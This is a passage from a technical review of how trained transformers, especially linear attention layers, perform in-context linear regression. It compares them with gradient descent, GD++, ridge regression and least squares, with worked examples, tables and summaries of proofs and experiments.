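This rules out the network choosing a single family. It doesn't rule out the construction of Bai and colleagues, which also averages when several candidates do about equally well on the validation part. It also doesn't show that the network computes the $\beta_k$, because any network with near-minimal loss produces this average.

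Panwar and colleagues also trained transformers on mixtures of regression tasks. In one mixture, half the tasks had Gaussian weights and half had only 3 nonzero weights. The trained network came close to least squares on the first kind and close to the Lasso on the second, and its implied weights also matched those methods. Networks trained on one kind had much higher errors on the other. Mixtures that included sign vectors, decision trees or small neural networks gave similar results.

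Linear attention offers a third way to handle mixed noise, and here the weights are simple enough to read. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, trained linear attention networks on sequences whose noise level varied. The networks beat ridge regression with one constant noise estimate. They also beat GD++, a variant of gradient descent that transforms the inputs at each step. Networks restricted to diagonal weight matrices did as well as unrestricted ones, which made the analysis easier. One operation in these networks rescales every target:

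$$y_i \leftarrow \Big(1 + \omega \sum_j y_j^2\Big)\, y_i .$$

With a negative $\omega$, larger targets lead to more shrinkage. Noise makes the targets larger on average, so the sum gives a rough estimate of the noise. For standard normal inputs and many examples, $X^\top X$ is close to $nI$. If the weights also have variance 1, the best ridge solution is about $n/(n+\sigma^2)$ times the least-squares solution. The network can therefore adjust to the noise with a single multiplication instead of running and comparing several ridge regressions.

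### Depth and width

In the experiments so far, the networks were large enough to come close to the best predictor. To find out what smaller ones do, Akyürek and colleagues trained networks of different depths on noiseless problems and, for each depth, used the best hidden size, number of heads and learning rate. They averaged the prediction differences over cases with fewer examples than dimensions, with these results:

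| Depth | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 layer | One gradient descent step, but a poor fit in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 layers | Ridge regression |
| 8 layers or more | Least squares |

Stopping gradient descent early acts much like a ridge penalty, as the first section explained. This could account for the ridge result even though these data had no noise and the best penalty is therefore zero.

A similar sequence appeared when they varied the hidden size. Networks came close to ridge regression from a hidden size of 16 in 8 dimensions and 32 in 16 dimensions. Akyürek and colleagues' own construction for exact ridge regression needs a hidden size of at least 64 in 8 dimensions and 256 in 16, so they concluded that trained networks use their space more efficiently than the construction does. One possibility is that the networks use gradient descent, whose construction needs less space. The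 evidence is rough, though, because 16 was the smallest hidden size they tried.

For dimensions from 1 to 20, they also measured how large a network must be before its predictions match least squares more closely than ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1. One attention head was enough at every dimension. The required depth and hidden size rose in steps as the dimension grew, but the researchers tested only six values of each, so even a smooth increase would have looked like steps.

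### Does the algorithm change between phases?

The labels in the table record which method on a short list came closest. A single algorithm that improves gradually can pass through all three. Take noiseless examples with eigenvalues 12, 6 and 2, a true weight of 1 along each direction, and gradient descent with step size 1/12. The next table gives its squared prediction difference from three fixed methods, for standard normal queries:

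| Steps of gradient descent | From one gradient step | From ridge, penalty 1 | From least squares | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.94 | One step |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.54 | One step |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.24 | Ridge |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Ridge |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Least squares |

The closest method changes twice, even though every row uses gradient descent. If the list also included four gradient steps, the ridge phase would shrink or disappear. The phases that Akyürek and colleagues found could therefore equally come from one procedure that deeper networks carry further or from a different procedure at each depth.

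Panwar and colleagues proposed an explanation of the first kind, that shallow transformers resemble gradient descent because it may be the best approximation to the ideal predictor that their capacity allows. A theorem in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) supports this for the smallest case. When the inputs are standard normal, the single linear attention layer with the lowest training loss performs one step of gradient descent.

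However, the mechanism may really change between one layer and two. Akyürek and colleagues gave inputs and targets separate tokens. In a one-layer network, the token for $y_i$ contains no information about $x_i$ when attention reads it, so the layer cannot weight each target by the similarity of its input to the query, as a gradient step requires. A second layer lets the network first combine each input with its target. This probably explains at least part of the poor fit at one layer. There is no comparable obstacle between 2 and 16 layers, so gradual improvement seems more likely there.

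How much depth helps also depends on the number of examples. In 8 dimensions, by the formula in the first section, one gradient step of the best fixed size has an expected error of 0.69 after 4 examples, 0.18 after 40 and 0.009 after 1,000. Akyürek and colleagues measured their phases with fewer than 8 examples, where one step is least accurate.

Theoretical work on linear attention is consistent with this. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) found that when all tasks share the same input covariance, depth helps only if the number of examples is limited, but when the covariance changes from task to task, depth helps considerably even with unlimited examples.

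The distribution of the hidden weights matters as well. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studies transformers that can pool only a limited amount of information from the examples in each layer. When the weights are Gaussian and there are very many examples, several layers do no better than one layer that pools the same total amount. This is because the uncertainty left after a Gaussian measurement does not depend on the measured value, so the first layer's result should not change which measurement is best for the second.

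Raj and Reddy then considered weights with a tree-like structure, in which each task corresponds to one path from the root of a binary tree to a leaf. Here an early layer can find the right branch and later layers can concentrate on it, so extra depth helps by allowing a different kind of computation as well as more of the same one. Their trained networks followed this strategy, and interventions on the activations confirmed that intermediate results controlled what later layers extracted.

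Small networks also show that a network's error doesn't reveal how many steps of gradient descent it runs. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a two-layer transformer reached an average squared error of 0.000058 on problems with one input variable and an intercept, about the same as four steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5. But the known construction for this input format needs three layers to run two steps, so the network seems too small to have run four.

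A companion paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), presents a hand-built alternative that computes the least-squares line using layer normalization, an operation that rescales the vector at each position. This construction only partly accounts for the trained network's outputs, so the network must also use some other mechanism. The paper calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear".

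## Does one trained linear attention layer become one step of gradient descent?

In experiments first released in 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems and found that its weights matched the ones they had written down by hand for one step of gradient descent. The network is small enough to compare every weight, so the result doesn't rest on predictions alone. Proofs from 2023 explain why the weights match. But a single linear attention layer can do little with its examples except take a gradient step, so a match was much more likely than it would be in a larger network.

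### Trained weights and hand-built weights

Von Oswald and colleagues used noiseless regression problems with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. They drew every entry of the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and every hidden weight from a standard normal distribution. They gave the model tokens that already paired each input with its target, and computed the loss only on the prediction for the query.

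They compared the trained layer with the hand-built layer from the first section, which takes one gradient step from zero. The hand-built layer has one adjustable number, the step size, which they chose by a line search for the lowest average loss over 10,000 tasks.

On 10,000 further tasks they recorded three quantities:

- the difference between the two layers' predictions
- the cosine similarity between the two layers' sensitivities, where a sensitivity is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query
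- the distance between these sensitivities

For a fixed set of examples, both layers' predictions are linear in the query, so each layer's sensitivity to the query is exactly its implied weight vector. The third measure is necessary because cosine similarity ignores scale. By the end of training, the cosine similarity was almost exactly 1, and the two layers also agreed very closely on the other measures. Their losses also agreed when the researchers changed the number of examples and the dimension together.

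Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the two matrix products that determine the layer's output, $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$, both $11 \times 11$ here. In the hand-built layer, the first product is the identity on the ten input coordinates and zero elsewhere. The second has a single nonzero entry, in the corner that carries the targets, and the size of that entry sets the step size. To remove the arbitrary scaling between the two products, they computed the average $\beta$ of the diagonal of the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$, divided that product by $\beta$ and multiplied $P W_V$ by $\beta$. This also fixes the signs when both products have the wrong one, because $\beta$ is then negative.

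After this correction, the trained matrices looked the same as the hand-built ones. A third layer, built from the average of the two sets of products, had the same loss as the other two. Only this midpoint was tested, but the matrices are so small and look so similar that a different solution is unlikely. The trained layer's loss also rose in step with that of gradient descent when the inputs or hidden weights were scaled differently than in training.

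In many runs the loss changed abruptly during training, and this instability depended on the random seed. Adding a second attention head reduced it. The starting weights probably contributed, because they were close to zero and the prediction is a product of four matrices, which makes the gradient tiny at the start.

### Why the best layer takes a gradient step

The algebra of a single layer is short enough to work out which predictions it can make. Only the last row of $P W_V$ and the first $d$ columns of $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output. Write the last row as $(u^\top, s)$, with $d$ numbers in $u$ and one in $s$. Split the columns into a $d \times d$ block $A$ and a bottom row $r^\top$. The value that the query's position reads from example $i$ is then $u^\top x_i + s y_i$, and the attention weight on it is $x_i^\top A x_q + y_i\, r^\top x_q$. Up to a constant factor, the prediction is

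$$\hat y = \sum_i (u^\top x_i + s y_i)(x_i^\top A x_q + y_i\, r^\top x_q).$$

Multiplying out gives one term without any targets, one with $y_i^2$, and two in which $y_i$ appears once. The last two combine into

$$\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top B x_q, \qquad B = sA + u r^\top .$$

Flipping the sign of the hidden weight vector $w$, and of any noise, flips the sign of every target and of the correct answer. The flipped problem is as likely as the original, because the Gaussian distributions are symmetric around zero. The terms with no targets or with squared targets don't change, so they add the same amount to the prediction for two opposite answers, which can only increase the average error. The best layer therefore sets these terms to zero, and its prediction is $\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top B x_q$, which is exactly one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero, with preconditioner $B^\top$. The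 same holds if the sums include the query's own token, since its target slot is zero. Extra heads don't help, because their matrices $B$ add up to a single matrix.

The training data determine $B$. The loss is a convex quadratic function of $B$ with a single minimum, so any symmetry of the data must also be a symmetry of the best $B$. When the hidden weights are standard normal, flipping the sign of a coordinate or swapping two coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged, both for standard normal inputs and for the uniform inputs of the experiment. The sign flips force the off-diagonal entries of the best $B$ to be zero, and the swaps make its diagonal entries equal. So the best $B$ is a multiple of the identity, and the best layer takes a plain gradient step.

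The theorem by Mahankali and colleagues from the previous section proves that a trained linear attention layer implements one step of gradient descent when the inputs and hidden weights are standard normal and the noise is Gaussian. The result holds for every layer with the lowest possible loss, not only the hand-built one. The training loss favors ridge regression for any network, but ridge regression needs the inverse $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$. This layer's implied weights are at most quadratic in the inputs, so the closest it can come is one gradient step.

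When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer uses a preconditioner that compensates. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked it out for Gaussian inputs with any covariance, standard normal hidden weights and no noise. If the covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the best layer multiplies the averaged gradient along direction $i$ by

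$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With many examples, the multiplier is close to $1/\lambda_i$, which removes the differences between directions. With few examples, the sum in the denominator dominates, so the multipliers become more equal. Suppose five of ten directions have eigenvalue 1 and the other five have eigenvalue 0.1. A layer trained with 1,000 examples per task multiplies the gradient by 0.99 and 9.5 in the two groups, close to the full correction of 1 and 10. A layer trained with 10 examples per task uses 0.61 and 1.5. Ahn and colleagues compare the extra term to a regularizer whose strength depends on the sample size. With few examples, the gradient along a weak direction is mostly noise from the other directions, and multiplying it by 10 would do more harm than good.

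### Does training reach this optimum?

A proof about the lowest loss doesn't guarantee that training gets there. The prediction multiplies entries of one matrix by entries of the other, so the loss is not convex in the weights, and training could in principle stall. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it doesn't, under four assumptions:

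1. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Lambda$, the hidden weights are standard normal, and there is no noise.
2. The loss is the average over infinitely many tasks, so there is no sampling error.
3. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
4. The weights start in a particular pattern and at a small enough scale.

If $n$ is the number of examples per training task and $m$ is the number in a new task, the trained layer predicts

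$$\hat y = x_q^\top \Big(\Lambda + \tfrac{1}{n}\Lambda + \tfrac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{n} I\Big)^{-1} \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m y_i x_i\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$. The matrix in front is the preconditioner of Ahn and colleagues, and the last factor is the averaged first gradient with its sign reversed. The two groups worked independently.

The fourth assumption is more restrictive than it looks. The starting pattern sets $u$ and $r$ to zero, makes $s$ positive, and fills $A$ with a random matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. By the formula for $B$, this layer already takes a gradient step with a random preconditioner before training. The sign-flip argument also shows that $u$ and $r$ stay at zero. Flipping the sign of $w$ flips the sign of the error but not the effect of a small change in $u$ or $r$ on the prediction, so the gradients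 for $u$ and $r$ average to zero, and training only has to find the right preconditioner. Zhang and colleagues chose this pattern because it keeps the two matrices balanced in size throughout training, and they left other starting points to future work.

Von Oswald and colleagues instead started every entry of their layers from small random numbers and trained with uniform inputs, random batches and the Adam optimizer, so the theorem doesn't cover their experiment. Their experiment shows that an ordinary training run can reach the gradient step from a start that doesn't favour it. The theorem adds that an idealized version of training doesn't get stuck, for any dimension and any input covariance.

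### One step leaves half the error

A trained layer can match gradient descent very closely and still be poor at regression. Take standard normal inputs, no noise, and the gradient averaged over the $n$ examples. A step of size $\eta$ from zero leaves a weight error of $(I - \eta S)w$, where $S = X^\top X/n$. The average of $S$ is the identity, and the average of $S^2$ is the identity times $(n+d+1)/n$. The expected squared error, as a fraction of the error of always predicting zero, is therefore

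$$1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\, \frac{n+d+1}{n}.$$

This is smallest at $\eta = n/(n+d+1)$, where it equals $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. The formulas of Ahn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both reduce to the same step size when the covariance is the identity. (Without the division by $n$, it is the $1/(n+d+1)$ of the first section.)

With 10 examples in 10 dimensions the step size is $10/21 = 0.476$, and 52 per cent of the error remains. Least squares leaves none. The uniform inputs of the experiment have slightly lighter tails than Gaussian ones, which changes the $d+1$ in these formulas to $d - 0.2$ and leaves 49.5 per cent. The next table gives the results for other numbers of examples in 10 dimensions with standard normal inputs:

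| Examples | Best step size | Error left by one step | Error left by least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 52% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.65 | 35% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1% | 0% |

One step does badly because ten random examples cover the directions of the input space very unevenly. The eigenvalues of $S$ average 1, but with as many examples as dimensions, some are close to zero and others are well above 2. A step of 1 overshoots in directions with large eigenvalues, and a smaller step hardly moves the weights in directions with small ones, so even the best step size works poorly for both. With many more examples than dimensions, every eigenvalue is close to 1, and a single step of nearly 1 is almost enough.

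Noise slightly shortens the step, whose size is the only thing the layer can adjust. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the formula from Mahankali and colleagues gives a step size of $n/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.455 for the ten-example case with $\sigma^2 = 1$.

The step size in the predictor of Zhang and colleagues also stays fixed in the weights after training. Suppose a layer trained on tasks with 10 examples in 10 dimensions gets a new task with a million examples. The averaged gradient is almost exactly right, since $S$ is almost the identity, but the layer still multiplies it by 0.476. Its predictions are therefore a little under half the correct values, and about 27 per cent of the error remains however long the sequence gets. In general, one part of the error shrinks like $1/m$ and another like $1/n^2$, and only longer training sequences reduce the second. A person running gradient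 descent would choose a larger step with so many examples, or take a second step.

### Was the match inevitable?

*Gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the evidence of von Oswald and colleagues in detail. It accepts that the trained layer takes a gradient step, which it calls "a cool finding". But it argues that linear models can represent only a small class of functions, and that one gradient step on a linear model is itself a linear transform. On this view, it is "almost a given" that a linear attention layer can represent such a step, so the result is weak evidence for gradient descent in the nonlinear transformers that people use.

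The post's argument proves too much. The layer is linear in the query once the examples are fixed, but so is least squares, which no single linear attention layer can compute for every set of examples. The layer is limited by how it can use the examples, and this makes the objection stronger than the post made it. By the sign-flip argument, the best single layer takes a preconditioned gradient step whatever the distribution of the inputs, as long as each hidden weight vector is as likely as its opposite. The experiment could not have found ridge regression or the Newton-Schulz iteration, because neither was available to the layer.

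Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear targets with nonlinear ones, such as the outputs of a neural network with random weights. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, although the task is no longer linear regression. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using any more complex structure in the targets. In that setting, the gradient step reflects what the layer can do, and we learn little about the task from it.

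The best reply to the objection starts from the word "almost", which a footnote in the post says is "doing a lot of work". The footnote credits the researchers with checking that the equivalence holds in practice, and that check could have failed. In 10 dimensions, 121 numbers in the two matrix products affect the prediction, and only a small set of their possible values gives a plain gradient step. Training could have stalled near the starting point, where the layer predicts roughly zero, or a short run could have left useless terms in place. The experiment shows that ordinary training finds the right values. It doesn't show that training would produce gradient descent rather than another algorithm if both were possible, because no other algorithm was available to the layer. The comments under the post discuss GD++, theories of prediction in the brain, and whether language models refine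 their predictions from layer to layer, but not this point.

The formula $\eta\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_q$ is a gradient step, but it is also a form of kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts with a sum of the known targets, each weighted by the similarity of its input to the query (here, their dot product). Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged this second description but argued that it is limited because it considers only one layer. Gradient descent has a second step that works on the residuals left by the first, and a kernel smoother does not. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, with each update scaled to 0.75 of its size, the loss kept falling just as it did for gradient descent. The layer was not trained to do this, since the training loss depended only on the query's prediction after one pass. It can do so by design, because the same matrices that update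 the query's target slot also update the examples' targets.

*Gradient descent in activation space* also asks why networks with two layers match GD++ while a single layer matches plain gradient descent. The answer follows from the algebra above. GD++ changes the inputs as well as the targets, and a layer does this through the upper rows of $P W_V$. Those rows have no effect on that layer's own prediction, so changing the inputs matters only if another layer follows. A network with two linear attention layers can therefore implement either plain gradient descent or something better.

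## What do several trained linear attention layers compute?

If one trained linear attention layer takes one gradient step, a stack of $K$ layers could take $K$ steps. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such stacks and found that they generally did better than $K$ steps of plain gradient descent with a tuned step size. Their predictions matched those of GD++, a variant in which each layer also changes the inputs. Later work found GD++ in the weights of trained networks, but also showed that it does not adequately describe what the networks compute when the noise varies from task to task.

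### How GD++ works

Each layer of GD++ updates the targets with a gradient step, like the single layer of the previous section. At the same time it replaces every input, including the query, by

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\, x_j ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. (Von Oswald and colleagues store the inputs as columns, so they write $XX^\top$.) The layer needs no extra attention head for this. Its attention weights are already the dot products $x_i^\top x_j$, so if the value vectors carry the inputs as well as the targets, position $j$ receives $\sum_i x_i\, x_i^\top x_j = X^\top X x_j$.

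Changing the inputs in this way does not change the answer. Write $H = I - \gamma X^\top X$, and suppose that $H$ has an inverse. Then $w^\top x = (H^{-1}w)^\top (Hx)$ for every input, so the new examples follow a linear rule too, with weights $H^{-1}w$, and the new query has the same target as the old one. However, the curvature changes. The matrix $X^\top X$ becomes $H X^\top X H$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes

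$$\lambda\,(1-\gamma\lambda)^2 .$$

This shrinks large eigenvalues and hardly affects small ones. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and $\gamma = 1/3$, the first becomes $(2/3)^2 = 0.444$ and the second 0.00993, so the condition number falls from 100 to about 45 in one layer. The gradient step in that layer still uses the old inputs, so the benefit begins in the next layer, where the largest eigenvalue is smaller and the network can take a step 2.25 times as long without overshooting.

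The next table continues the example. Each layer uses $\gamma = 1/(3\lambda_{\max})$ and a step size of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the inputs it receives. Plain gradient descent uses a step size of 1 throughout.

| Layer | Condition number of its inputs | Slow direction recovered, GD++ | Slow direction recovered, plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
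| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 45 | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | 9.3 | 18% | 4% |
| 6 | 2.3 | 64% | 6% |
| 8 | 1.07 | 99% | 8% |

Plain gradient descent needs about 460 steps to reach 99 per cent, as calculated in the first section. GD++ is barely ahead after two layers, but each layer divides the condition number by up to 9/4, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. Progress is faster still once the eigenvalues are close together. If the smaller eigenvalue is a fraction $e$ below the larger one, it is only $\tfrac34 e^2 + \tfrac14 e^3$ below after the next layer.

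Squaring the error at each step is typical of second-order methods such as Newton's method. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved in 2024 that GD++ belongs in this class. With suitable settings, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the least-squares prediction (relative to the size of the query and the weights) in a number of layers that grows like $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. The theorem shows that such settings exist for all problems whose eigenvalues lie in a known range, but not that training finds them. They suggest that this result may explain why standard transformers resemble Newton's method, a resemblance the next section discusses.

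The networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained used a larger $\gamma$ than the one in the table. For problems with 25 examples, they measured eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 tasks, and a two-layer network that applied the same layer twice learned $\gamma = 0.099$. If the eigenvalues fill that range, the formula with this $\gamma$ reduces the condition number from about 80 to about 16, while the cautious choice $1/(3\lambda_{\max}) = 0.043$ would reduce it only to about 36. But $\gamma$ cannot be too large, because a direction with $\gamma\lambda = 1$ is multiplied by zero and later layers can no longer use it. Von Oswald and colleagues found that condition numbers rose sharply once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.1.

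### Five layers with separate weights

The harder test used five layers, each with its own weights. For comparison, von Oswald and colleagues gave each step of GD++ its own step size and its own $\gamma$. They tuned these 10 numbers to solve the regression problems, not to imitate the network. The last $\gamma$ has no effect because no layer follows it. Early in training, the network's predictions were close to those of plain gradient descent. By the end, they agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++, and the loss was close to zero. A 12-layer network with four heads per layer and MLPs also resembled GD++ closely.

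When the inputs have 10 dimensions, the matrix products in the five layers have 1,210 entries, so 10 parameters describe the network very compactly. But any two predictors with almost no error must agree on data like the training data, so comparing the network with GD++ on other data is more informative. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled the inputs or drew them from other distributions, the network still behaved much like GD++, though the match was worse far from the training range. They had also clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 after every layer, in both the network and GD++, which limited how high either loss could go and so how much the two losses could differ.

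A test of the weights had shown what a single trained layer computes, but the same test failed for five layers. Von Oswald and colleagues rescaled each layer's matrices as before and averaged them with the GD++ matrices, but the averaged network had a higher loss, except for some random seeds. They suggested that scalings in one layer affect those in others, and left a better correction to future work.

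Averaging can fail even for networks that make the same predictions, and separate layers add a new way for this to happen, so the failure isn't evidence against GD++. For example, if two layers run plain gradient descent with step sizes 0.5 and 1.5, swapping the sizes leaves the predictions unchanged because the order of the steps does not matter. Averaging the original and swapped networks gives a network that takes two steps of size 1. Along a direction with eigenvalue 2, the step of size 0.5 removes all of the error in both original networks. The averaged network multiplies the error by $(1-2)^2 = 1$, so it removes none.

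However, without this test, von Oswald and colleagues could conclude only that the untied network's predictions match those of GD++ on data near the training range, not that its layers carry out the steps of GD++.

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix. This task is in-context regression when the block is a single number. The matrices had condition numbers of about 1,000, which made them hard to complete. The researchers then simplified the trained networks by removing attention heads, rounding similar weights to a common value and deleting small ones, checking that the error did not rise. They found that one head per layer was enough, that the matrix products were almost diagonal, and that three numbers described each layer.

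These layers change the inputs and take a gradient step on the targets, as GD++ does. The input change uses roughly $1/\lambda_{\max}$ in place of $\gamma$, and the gradient step size is about $1.9/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue that typically occurs at that layer during training. This step size is just below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, above which gradient descent diverges. Lutz and colleagues ran the simplified rule alongside the original networks and compared all activations after every layer. Averaged over 10 seeds, the squared difference per entry was at most 0.0006, which is under one per cent of the average squared entry of the input matrix.

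The mechanisms match at every layer, which makes it very unlikely that the outputs agree by coincidence. However, the rule came from the networks' weights, so the comparison checks that the simplification lost little rather than testing a prediction made in advance. The result also partly answers the question that the theorem of Vladymyrov and colleagues left open, because ordinary training did find the fast version here.

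### Minima, critical points and trained networks

Ahn and colleagues asked in 2023 whether minimizing the training loss leads a network with several layers to implement gradient descent. Their results for deeper networks are weaker than their result for a single layer, and most assume that many weights are zero. In the simplest version, each layer can update the targets but not the inputs, and its only free matrix, $A_\ell$, sets the attention weights between inputs. In the broader version, each layer also has a matrix $B_\ell$ that changes the inputs.

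| Network | What may vary | Solution | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | All weights | One preconditioned step | Global minimum, proved |
| Two layers, standard normal inputs | Symmetric $A_\ell$ | Two steps with a separate step size per coordinate | Global minimum among these networks, proved |
| Any depth | $A_\ell$ | Steps with preconditioner $a_\ell \Sigma^{-1}$ | Points with gradient as small as desired, proved |
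| Any depth | $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ | The same, with inputs changed as in GD++ | Points with gradient as small as desired, proved |
| Three layers | As in either row above | As in the matching row | Found by training, five runs each |

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and each $a_\ell$ is a single number.

Under the simplest restriction, an $L$-layer network performs $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent whatever its matrices $A_\ell$ are. The theorems therefore do not show that training prefers gradient descent to other methods. They concern which preconditioner it chooses. (In a 2025 thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) notes that the preconditioner is really the transpose of $A_\ell$, which Ahn and colleagues and several later papers left out. For the symmetric matrices above it makes no difference.)

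For any depth, Ahn and colleagues assumed that the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the hidden weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. This is an isotropic problem, one with no preferred direction, in distorted coordinates. The preconditioner $\Sigma^{-1}$ removes the distortion, and the network then takes plain gradient descent steps of size $a_\ell$. Because the preconditioner is fixed in the network's weights, it cannot remove the unevenness of a particular set of examples, but the matrices $B_\ell$ can, since the change they make to the inputs depends on the examples. When $\Sigma$ is the identity, the solution with both kinds of matrix is exactly GD++.

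A critical point is a set of weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Training stops there, but the point may be a poor solution or a saddle, where a small change in the weights can lower the loss. The theorems for any depth show only that networks of the given form include some whose gradient is as close to zero as one likes, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient may never reach exactly zero. Ahn and colleagues also proved that the loss can have several critical points. These arguments don't show that the solutions are the best ones or that training reaches them. The convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues covers only one layer, and *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) still describes the work of Ahn and colleagues as characterizing the optimum without proving that training reaches it.

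The experiments suggest that training does reach this solution. Ahn and colleagues trained three layers on inputs with 5 dimensions, whose covariance had eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. The loss fell almost to zero, and every $A_\ell$ approached a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the network did not run plain gradient descent. When the layers could also change the inputs, the preconditioners grew from the first layer to the last. In the worked example above, step sizes likewise grow as the largest eigenvalue shrinks. But Ahn and colleagues imposed the restrictions during training, so their experiments don't show that a network with all its weights free would learn this form.

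Ott studied two layers that share one matrix $A$, on isotropic problems in two dimensions, and computed the best $A$ exactly. With fewer than 15 examples, it is diagonal. With 15 or more, it also contains a part that rotates the gradient. A likely reason is that two layers with the same step size cannot remove the error along two eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, while steps of $1/\lambda_1$ and $1/\lambda_2$ would. If the eigenvalues are known, adding the right amount of rotation to the shared matrix also removes the error. For eigenvalues 1.2 and 0.8 (with the gradient averaged over the examples), a step size of 1 with a rotation part of 0.204 leaves no error after two layers.

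Bordelon and colleagues followed idealized training in a simplified deep network that also has one shared matrix and cannot change its inputs. On isotropic problems, training from zero keeps the matrix a multiple of the identity, and the final loss equals that of $L$ gradient steps with the best possible step size, so the network learns plain gradient descent.

If the covariance is uneven but the same for every task, the network learns a preconditioner instead, which forms at different speeds in different directions. With very many examples per task, its entry $\gamma_k$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ grows at the rate

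$$\omega_k \lambda_k^2 \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_k \gamma_k}{L}\Big)^{2L-1},$$

where $\omega_k$ is the variance of the hidden weight in that direction. If the hidden weights have equal variance, an eigenvalue of 1 starts with 100 times the rate of an eigenvalue of 0.1. A network whose training stops early may therefore have a suitable step size for the strong directions and hardly any correction for the weak ones.

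### What any stack of linear layers maintains

Vladymyrov and colleagues proved a result that requires no restriction on the weights. Give each example one token $(x_i, y_i)$ and let positions read only from the examples. After layer $\ell$, the tokens always have the form

$$x_i^\ell = M x_i + y_i u, \qquad y_i^\ell = a\, y_i - w_\ell^\top x_i, \qquad y_q^\ell = -\,w_\ell^\top x_q ,$$

where the matrix $M$, the vectors $u$ and $w_\ell$ and the number $a$ differ between layers and depend on the examples in complicated ways. So every layer maintains an implicit linear model, whose weights $w_\ell$ determine its prediction for any query.

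This limits what the network can express. For example, Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that with many standard normal inputs, no layer's targets can resemble the square of the first input coordinate. But the theorem is weak evidence about the algorithm a trained network learns, because it holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

If each weight matrix is diagonal, the updates to $w_\ell$ contain the gradient at the current weights and a vector that carries over gradients from earlier layers, known as momentum. Vladymyrov and colleagues describe the result as a complex variant of preconditioned gradient descent. This description is loose, since the coefficients are matrices that depend on the examples, and a very wide range of procedures would fit it.

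### When the noise varies between tasks

In a diagonal network, four numbers per layer fully determine what attention does. Two of them produce GD++; one controls the change to the inputs, and the other controls the gradient step. The third shrinks the targets when they are large to adjust for noise, as described in an earlier section. The fourth, $\omega_{xy}$, adds to each input a multiple of its target times the vector $\sum_j y_j x_j$.

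The effect of $\omega_{xy}$ appears only in the next layer. Let $w^*$ be the least-squares weights and $r_i$ the part of target $i$ that they fail to fit. If one ignores a further preconditioning effect, the first layer moves each example's input by $\omega_{xy}\, r_i\, X^\top X w^*$. A gradient step from zero uses the sum of the targets times the inputs, which is now

$$\Big(1 + \omega_{xy} \sum_i r_i^2\Big)\, X^\top X w^* .$$

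This is the ordinary first gradient multiplied by a scaling factor. When $\omega_{xy}$ is negative, noisier examples leave larger residuals and so get a smaller step, which has much the same effect as a larger ridge penalty.

Vladymyrov and colleagues trained networks of one to seven layers on problems with 20 examples in 10 dimensions and noise whose standard deviation varied between sequences. GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one constant penalty, and adding layers soon stopped helping. Two-layer full and diagonal networks did little better, since they also used a compromise noise level. With three or more layers, they improved over the whole range of noise. With five or more, they matched or beat a ridge regression that estimated the noise from its own residuals and had two further tuned parameters. That estimator needed about 100 iterations when it used gradient descent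 instead of a matrix inverse.

These results are the best of five training runs, and the explanation of the step size is based on a simplified pair of layers, not on measurements inside the trained networks. Still, GD++ clearly does not describe what the networks learned here. Linear attention layers learn GD++ when the noise is absent or constant, but they learn additional operations when trained on several noise levels.

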